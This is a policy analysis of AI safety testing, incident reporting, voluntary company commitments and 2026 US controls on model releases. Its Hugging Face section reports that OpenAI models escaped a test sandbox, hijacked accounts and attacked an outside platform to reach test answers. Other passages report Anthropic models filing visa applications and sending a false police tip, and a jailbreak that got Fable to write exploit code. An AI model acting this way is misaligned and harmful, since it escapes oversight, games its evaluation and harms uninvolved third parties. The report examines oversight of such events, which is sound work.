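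CAISI's independence is in doubt too. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. The former officials spoke anonymously, but their account fits an October report from Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

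A White House that relies on the office's findings may well fund it better. The danger is that the same people would then receive the test results, negotiate with the companies and promote American AI abroad. If a result were awkward for them, nobody outside would know it existed.

### What officials knew about the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 tested how information reaches officials when something goes wrong inside a company. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a closed environment that supposedly had no direct internet access. Around July 9, the models began to break out through a previously unknown software flaw. They inferred that the answers to their test were on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and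 attacked it from July 11 to 13 with tens of thousands of automated actions. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes this as the first verified public case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation without human direction.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and was the first to disclose it, announcing on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI didn't find evidence of the escape until July 18 or 19, and announced on July 21 that the models were its own. By July 23, Kratsios had been briefed on that disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). Officials may have heard privately before then, but these accounts mention no earlier warning. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026)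 were still asking Sam Altman for a briefing.

OpenAI had agreements with both CAISI and AISI throughout, but neither put an observer inside the company's own experiments, and one of the models involved was not yet public. Covino and colleagues therefore want the voluntary framework under the June executive order to cover a model as soon as a company starts using it internally. They also cite media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to an incident like this. The government would not have learned of that warning by testing the finished model.

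A reporting law would not have helped much in July either. OpenAI announced the attack at most three days after discovering it, while the EU's code of practice allows between two and fifteen days for reports of serious incidents. Most of the delay came before the discovery, when nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack. Covino and colleagues judge that it fell below the reporting thresholds in the California, Illinois and New York laws, so those laws probably didn't apply. Even when an incident does trigger them, they require little more than a summary.

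The case for a legal duty is stronger for what happened earlier, because near misses are often the most useful incidents to report and the easiest for a company to keep to itself. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face and searched the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. If either company had recognised and reported this activity, officials would have had almost two months to ask how OpenAI was containing its models.

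Congress responded to the attack mainly with proposals for more government power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model, according to a news story posted by Lieu's office. The White House showed companies the administration's framework in early August but didn't let them photograph it. The framework had no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

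### Whether penalties make companies less candid

The 2025 tests offer some support for the argument that companies are more candid with an evaluator who cannot fine them. Anthropic gave government testers its own list of known vulnerabilities, along with the design of its safeguards. A company that risked a fine for every known weakness would have good reason to withhold such a list or not compile one.

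Partnership doesn't remove a company's motive to stay silent about incidents that harm outsiders, because the company may face lawsuits, police inquiries and bad publicity however friendly its evaluator is. Candour can even put it at a disadvantage to a rival that finds the same behaviour in its own logs and keeps quiet. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. Another model had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force publicly condemned the "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and demanded that the company help those affected.

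The task force then told all AI companies that reporting was "not optional", but it named no penalty for failing to report. Companies learn from this that officials may treat a disclosure as an offence, but not whether or how they would be punished for concealment. In terms of Scholz's model of repeated cooperation, the statement lowers the reward for cooperating without clearly increasing the penalty for evasion.

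A better-designed duty would reverse those incentives by punishing companies more for reporting an incident late, or not at all, than for the incident itself. Confidential reporting in aviation relies on a similar idea. A duty would also apply to every developer, so the honest ones would no longer be alone in the headlines. It would still need a sensible definition of an incident, which Congress has never written, and an agency with enough staff to check the reports. A threshold set too high would let companies legally stay silent about the next incident like Hugging Face, while one set too low would send an office with CAISI's budget more reports than it could handle.

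Outsiders can count only the incidents that somebody disclosed, so they mostly have to guess how candid companies are now. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask each developer how many times in the past year a model used internally exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company disclosed to a government body, to anyone affected or to the public. If companies disclosed only a small share, that would seriously weaken the claim that voluntary relationships produce openness. Until someone has that figure, the evidence favours keeping weaknesses that testers and developers find together free of penalties, and making it compulsory to report real incidents.

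### Britain's plans for statutory powers

The UK may soon try something like this combination. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as having to act carefully as calls for regulation grow. Its access lets Britain follow the most advanced work in other countries, and ministers don't want to lose that.

The government began to act in October, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out a package of security measures. The package included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). A week later, ministers tabled the clause Smith described, on inspecting and testing AI companies, for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

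The clause has only been tabled, and on November 18 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's approach. It also listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims, controls on models that companies use internally, mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop dangerous activity. A clause in a cyber security bill is unlikely to fill all these gaps, and it may not cover the biological safeguards that took up so much of AISI's time with OpenAI. Breese also found the government still struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

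Enforcement abroad would be difficult as well, since most frontier developers are American and could challenge an inspection or keep a model out of the British market. Ministers will also have to decide whether officials can use the results of AISI's voluntary tests to penalise companies. If so, developers will treat AISI's researchers as inspectors and share less with them. Otherwise, the government could learn of a serious danger from AISI and then have to prove it again with its formal powers before acting.

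## Whether AI developers keep their voluntary commitments

A government without such powers depends largely on developers' promises. Companies made major sets of promises to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to President Trump in September 2026. Researchers have measured the results of the first two. Their findings are relevant to the compliance test, but the headline percentages are less direct evidence than they appear.

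### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to look for dangers in their own models by attacking them (red-teaming), share safety information with governments and each other, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies also promised to mark AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

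The wording gave companies a lot of leeway. The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 could argue that it had committed to very little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Some commitments, such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", were so vague that a company could hardly fail to meet them.

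Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned this text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 judgments each. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports didn't count for or against a company.

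The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.)

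Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed similar agreements, so they would probably earn it now.

The scores are generous in some respects. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated images and sound, but many of them made no models that produce either. Without that commitment, the overall average drops to about 47 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other practices worked against those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

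### Why a low score doesn't prove a broken promise

Apple may have kept more of its promises than its score of 13 percent suggests, because the score depends on public evidence and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well but not publish how, because a detailed description would help a thief. Another may have given officials information that it isn't free to release. Wang and colleagues accept both explanations. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points for weight security, so the other companies could probably publish more.

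Half the companies scored zero on the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws, where nondisclosure is harder to excuse because a reward works only if outsiders know about it. Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier inquiry whose findings match their results. A year after the first signing, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. There was evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. The replies were the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that the pattern doesn't just reflect what companies put on their websites.

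It is much harder to tell whether the pledges changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues scored companies only once, after they had signed, and had no scores from before 2023. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but a company has to do that anyway to sell a model. Researchers who study chemical-industry pledges can compare members with firms that didn't join, but nearly all the leading American AI developers of the time signed, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with.

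Differences among the signatories' scores suggest that many were promising what they already did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' existing practices fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The forum may have helped its members comply, but it is just as plausible that companies with large safety teams were more likely to join.

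### The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks

Outsiders can more easily check a promise to publish something. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and later additions brought the total to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

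By late 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments had published a framework. All twenty had promised to publish one, so the other eight's failure to do so is good evidence that they broke their commitment. The commitments did not prompt all twelve frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit. Counts from 2026 onwards will be weaker evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises, because California law now requires the largest developers to publish frameworks and signatories of the EU's code of practice must supply them to the AI Office.

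### What the published frameworks commit companies to

A company can keep the Seoul promise by publishing a framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

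A young industry can't be expected to match nuclear power, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. They therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion. If one company scores 80 on appointing a risk officer and 0 on internal audit, while another scores 0 and 80, each averages 40 but the peer ceiling is 80. For the real frameworks, the peer ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median.

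| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies have the weakest excuse because they can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without solving a scientific problem. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Technical gaps are easier to understand, because some of the methods don't exist yet. For models that slip out of human control, most companies could only describe research they hoped to do.

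These percentages measure what companies have written down, not how they behave. A company that scored 8 percent may be keeping every promise in its framework, and may take precautions it never mentions. The grading also involved judgment, and the benchmark came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the SaferAI researchers on the study. Another group might have weighted the criteria differently, though it would still have found the frameworks' wording vague.

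Vague wording is the most serious obstacle to holding companies to their commitments. Most of the frameworks qualify important actions, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and leave unclear who makes the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. In a hypothetical case, a company that promised it "may pause development if risks become severe" could not break that promise, because it would decide what counts as severe and would not have to pause even then. It would be easier to check a promise not to release any model that passes a named test of weapons knowledge until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying and failing to defeat the safeguards.

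### When a company rewrites its own promise

Companies can also change their frameworks after publishing them. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. When Anthropic dropped its safety guarantee for new models, it did give a reason, saying that its competitors were racing ahead.

The episode matters because it is one of the few known cases in which keeping a commitment would have required a developer to give something up. Anthropic also had the highest-scoring framework of the twelve, so its retreat is a bad sign for promises by companies less committed to safety.

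Defenders of voluntary schemes reply that these schemes are meant to allow revision. A company that wrote a threshold in 2023 may learn by 2026 that it measures the wrong thing, and should then be free to replace it without waiting for a legislature. Announcing a change openly is also more honest than quietly ignoring a rule. Wang and colleagues also count flexibility as an advantage, since companies can try different methods and pursue aims other than avoiding legal trouble. Stelling and colleagues concede that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain.

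This is a good defence of changes that follow new evidence about risk, but a weaker one of Anthropic's change, because a rival's speed doesn't make a model safer. Several developers' frameworks already measure risk relative to what competitors have released. If each company may relax its standards when another does, standards can fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. A published change log that gives the reason for each revision would at least let outsiders distinguish changes based on new evidence from changes made to keep up with rivals.

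Criticizing companies for withdrawing commitments also creates a perverse incentive to promise less in future frameworks. Anthropic drew criticism for withdrawing a guarantee, while companies that had never offered one had nothing to withdraw.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

The newest pledge is the White House accord of September 29, 2026, which the companies signed as calls grew for tighter limits on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump posted a two-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on Truth Social, while Duball and Londono describe a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These are almost certainly two names for one agreement, because the six signatories, the White House meeting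 and the four points all match.

The accord has four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
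3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

This list is sensible and addresses some of the gaps that SaferAI found in governance. The passage on hacking responds to tests, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which their models reached outside systems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

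Nobody can penalise a company for ignoring the accord, and no official is responsible for deciding whether one has. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Duball quotes him giving a practical reason, that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. CAISI and AISI have shown that outsiders can do this when a company gives them access.

The signatories' past conduct is a rough guide to whether they will keep to the accord. All of the six except xAI also signed the 2023 commitments, and Wang and colleagues scored those five between 50 percent (Nvidia) and 83 percent (OpenAI). Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 and scored well above average but did not sign the accord.

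The accord had no dates in September. The companies agreed on dates when they met Trump's Super Intelligence Force on December 3, 2026, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's announcement, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the five commitments. The last column below shows what the public could verify on December 3.

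| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team and its powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
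| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Nothing, unless the company reports the meeting |

The dates are an improvement on 2023, when companies made commitments without deadlines. Their order is odd, though, because companies must hire auditors by the end of December, a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The board review has the weakest wording, since companies only "will aim to" hold it. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date before any outsider had examined a model.

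It isn't clear how independent the auditors will be, either. The companies will choose and presumably pay them, as companies do with financial auditors. But financial auditors work to standards that their clients didn't write, and they can lose their licences for approving false accounts. AI auditors under the accord have neither constraint so far.

### What makes a pledge checkable

Wang and colleagues draw several lessons from the 2023 commitments. A pledge should include a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. It should also suit the company that signs it, because some of the 2023 signatories promised to protect the weights of powerful models while developing few or none. Companies should report publicly on what they did, perhaps six months after signing, and say what they changed because of the pledge. Reporting those changes would help readers judge the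 pledge's effect, since a company would have to separate new precautions from existing ones.

The weaknesses in the safety frameworks suggest that a framework should use measurable thresholds, name the person who decides when a model has crossed one, and specify the safeguards that must then be ready. It also needs a dated change log, so that a company can't quietly weaken its promises.

These ideas would make the accord's commitment to "hire an external auditor" firmer. A company could name its auditor by December 31, publish a list of what the auditor will examine, and commit to a date for a public summary of the findings. The summary would also have to include whether the auditor got all the access it asked for. Little of this would expose secrets. An auditor can report whether a company's protection of model weights met a published standard without revealing how the protection works,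 and can give the details to government testers in confidence. Wang and colleagues note that a 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse already followed some of their recommendations.

Being able to check a pledge does not make it enforceable. Anyone could see that eight Seoul signatories had published nothing, but the commitments contained no penalty for it. Checking still matters because it gives customers, investors and legislators something to act on. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) argues that soft law, meaning standards without legal force, was never supposed to be permanent, and that relying on it indefinitely leaves the public with no enforceable accountability. The accord's own reference to possible legislation supports this view. Legislators could copy requirements that auditors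 had tried out on real models, provided the companies let legislators see the results.

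## How voluntary review in the United States became control over model releases

A voluntary scheme can turn into government control without legislation. In June 2026, the US government invited developers to share their new models, ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models, and asked OpenAI to hold back its newest one. Congress passed no law on any of these measures. By July, each company had waited for a signal from the government before making a frontier model generally available.

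### A contract dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute between the government and Anthropic began when the Department of Defense wanted the company to lift its restrictions on military use before signing a contract. Anthropic had imposed them to keep its models out of autonomous lethal weapons, according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026). Since February the administration has fought in federal court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation for suppliers that could endanger military systems. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

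In this dispute, the developer wanted tighter limits and the government wanted them removed. The dispute had nothing to do with whether a model was safe to release, but it affected how people interpreted later events. When officials restricted Anthropic's models on security grounds four months later, their administration was already fighting the company in court, so outsiders could not rule out that a grudge had motivated the restrictions.

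### The June 2 executive order

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a review process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure could use the model early.

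Officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive to make the process. A draft in May gave the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30-day period ends with release to trusted partners, and that the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have exclusive access. A developer could hand over a model on March 1, release it to partners on March 31 and still have no date for selling it to everyone else. Many reports nonetheless described the 30 days as a wait before public release.

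The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because it doesn't limit the authority agencies already hold by law, which another clause preserves. A third clause denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that needed permission could not sue based on the disclaimer.

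### How export law took two models off the market

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an existing power to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on June 9. Both share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", according to the extract that NewsTimes (2026) reprinted from Bloomberg.

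Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the requirement covered foreign customers in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality and about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and meant to block Fable for Americans too.

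Lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had this power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises serious doubts. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. An export inside the United States also requires a "release" of technology. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

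The government could reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes work out ordinary software's source code from the finished program, but the rules don't treat sharing that program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Legion Legaltech sued to challenge the controls on June 23, but Commerce lifted them a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

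### What set it off

Lutnick's letter didn't specify the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. A report from Amazon had prompted the directive. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration.

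The administration, by contrast, says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An official also told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. If so, officials mainly wanted time, and the jailbreak was only part of the reason. Tech Policy Press reports, based on a single source, that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

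According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks and, when asked, said CAISI had done that work. The government hasn't published the evaluation. The only public account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which writes that CAISI's researchers considered both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers gave the decision little support.

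The two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. One person familiar with the events told Axios that such a measure might have prevented the export controls. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes, and how easily other people could find it.

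Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two criteria. It might score high on ease of use, because an attacker would only have to phrase a request as a repair job. An official could therefore worry about how easy the trick was while a company, looking at the same result, was confident that it revealed nothing new. With a common scale, they could at least see what they disagreed about.

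Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 he allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to organisations on an approved list, which he reserved the right to change "at any time". On June 30 he removed the remaining controls, and Fable went back on sale the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside evaluators, computing power for tests, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As Spencer Fane notes, the letter defined no criteria for reimposing it and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

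### GPT-5.6 waits its turn

Two White House offices requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

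OpenAI followed the process but objected to it in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company didn't want government control of access to become "the long-term default", because such control kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, but it judged that cooperating was the strongest path to a wider release.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and the model went on general release on July 9. A White House official disputed the phrase "green light", telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." That was legally true, but OpenAI had waited for something that looked very much like permission, and itself called it a green light.

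Sam Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks but didn't describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the 13 days between preview and release made GPT-5.6 safer. The reasons given publicly for the delay were about what hackers and spies might do with the model, whereas the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own testing.

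### A framework the public can't read

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and fix software flaws. A person familiar with the clearinghouse told CNBC that it would also give the White House approval over which companies got new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own early customers. A White House official replied that companies alone decided the timing and scope of their releases.

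On August 4, officials met with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies to review the framework that the June order required. The White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" in Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its test of models' hacking ability, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and adversaries could learn which attacks worried the agency. But officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish who makes the decision, how long a review may last and how a developer can contest it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

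### Why companies couldn't easily refuse

After June 12, developers knew that refusing could lead to limits on the spread of their models. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal" to impose such limits if they didn't follow the pathway in the June order. The order set no penalty for staying out of the voluntary framework, but Kessler's answer effectively created one under export law.

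Delay also costs developers money. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, explained in an essay quoted by Willison (2026) that developers recover much of a model's high training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day delay would take up a quarter of it, and the 90 days in the May draft would have taken up three quarters. The loss is smaller if government testing overlaps with the company's own final checks, but a developer still has a strong reason to accept officials' requests rather than spend weeks arguing.

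Developers also couldn't find out in advance what would satisfy the government. Ball argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration didn't seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with releasing a model as capable as Mythos. Without a published standard, a company can't show that it has met the requirements and decline further demands, so it has to keep officials content until they stop asking. Ball's move to OpenAI, the subject of The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, gives him an interest in lighter controls, but Anthropic and OpenAI both described similar uncertainty.

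The argument for calling the system de facto licensing is that developers may suffer for refusing a request, even though the White House is right that no law requires approval. Officials have described only one refusal, Anthropic's, and export controls followed it. If another developer refused and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence for the White House's position.

### The case for what the government did

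The security concern was real. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable ran on the same underlying model, so its safeguards were the main barrier between the public and that ability. If they had failed broadly, attackers could have collected flaws in hospitals' or banks' software within hours, and would still have known about them after Fable was switched off. An official who couldn't tell on a Friday afternoon how serious Amazon's finding was had some reason to act before investigating.

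The government also reversed itself quickly. Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks, and OpenAI's customers waited 13 days after the preview of GPT-5.6 to get access. A legislature would probably have needed longer to write a rule. Some observers with little reason to favour the administration accept part of this defence. Christakis (2026) accepts in *The Anthropic episode* that the controls may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern. The Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos.

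Altman's praise for a "very productive process" is weaker evidence because he spoke just as OpenAI got its wide release, and the company would soon need officials' goodwill for its next model. He also said testing is good as long as it is "understandable, fair and quick". The GPT-5.6 review was fairly quick, but outsiders can't assess whether it was understandable or fair without knowing what officials asked for.

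### Critics on the left and right

The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. In one hypothetical example, officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, and nobody finds out. In another, a president delays one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The Center cites no real case of such favouritism, but the framework is secret, which would make a case hard to detect.

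Free-market groups have similar fears about political leverage. The James Madison Institute warned that an administration that controls a developer's access to revenue can extract concessions, which may at first serve the public and later restrict speech. The R Street Institute asked whether the government would use a kill switch every time a vulnerability surfaced, regardless of who reported it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised a different concern when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. He wrote that other countries wouldn't follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

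Members of Congress complained about the procedure. Kessler confirmed that the letter to Anthropic hadn't needed approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement.

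These critics of the 2026 process disagree about regulation. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. AEI, a conservative think tank, opposes government vetting and prefers standards that emerge from industry practice, because a licensing system could protect established companies from new ones. Anthropic, despite losing its models for 18 days, wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing two days before Lutnick's letter arrived, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

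Some large developers may prefer case-by-case decisions by officials to law. Just Security argues that companies with good access to the White House can gain more by influencing individual decisions than from a comprehensive statute that also binds officials. A start-up without lobbyists can't influence decisions this way, and it can't look up the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

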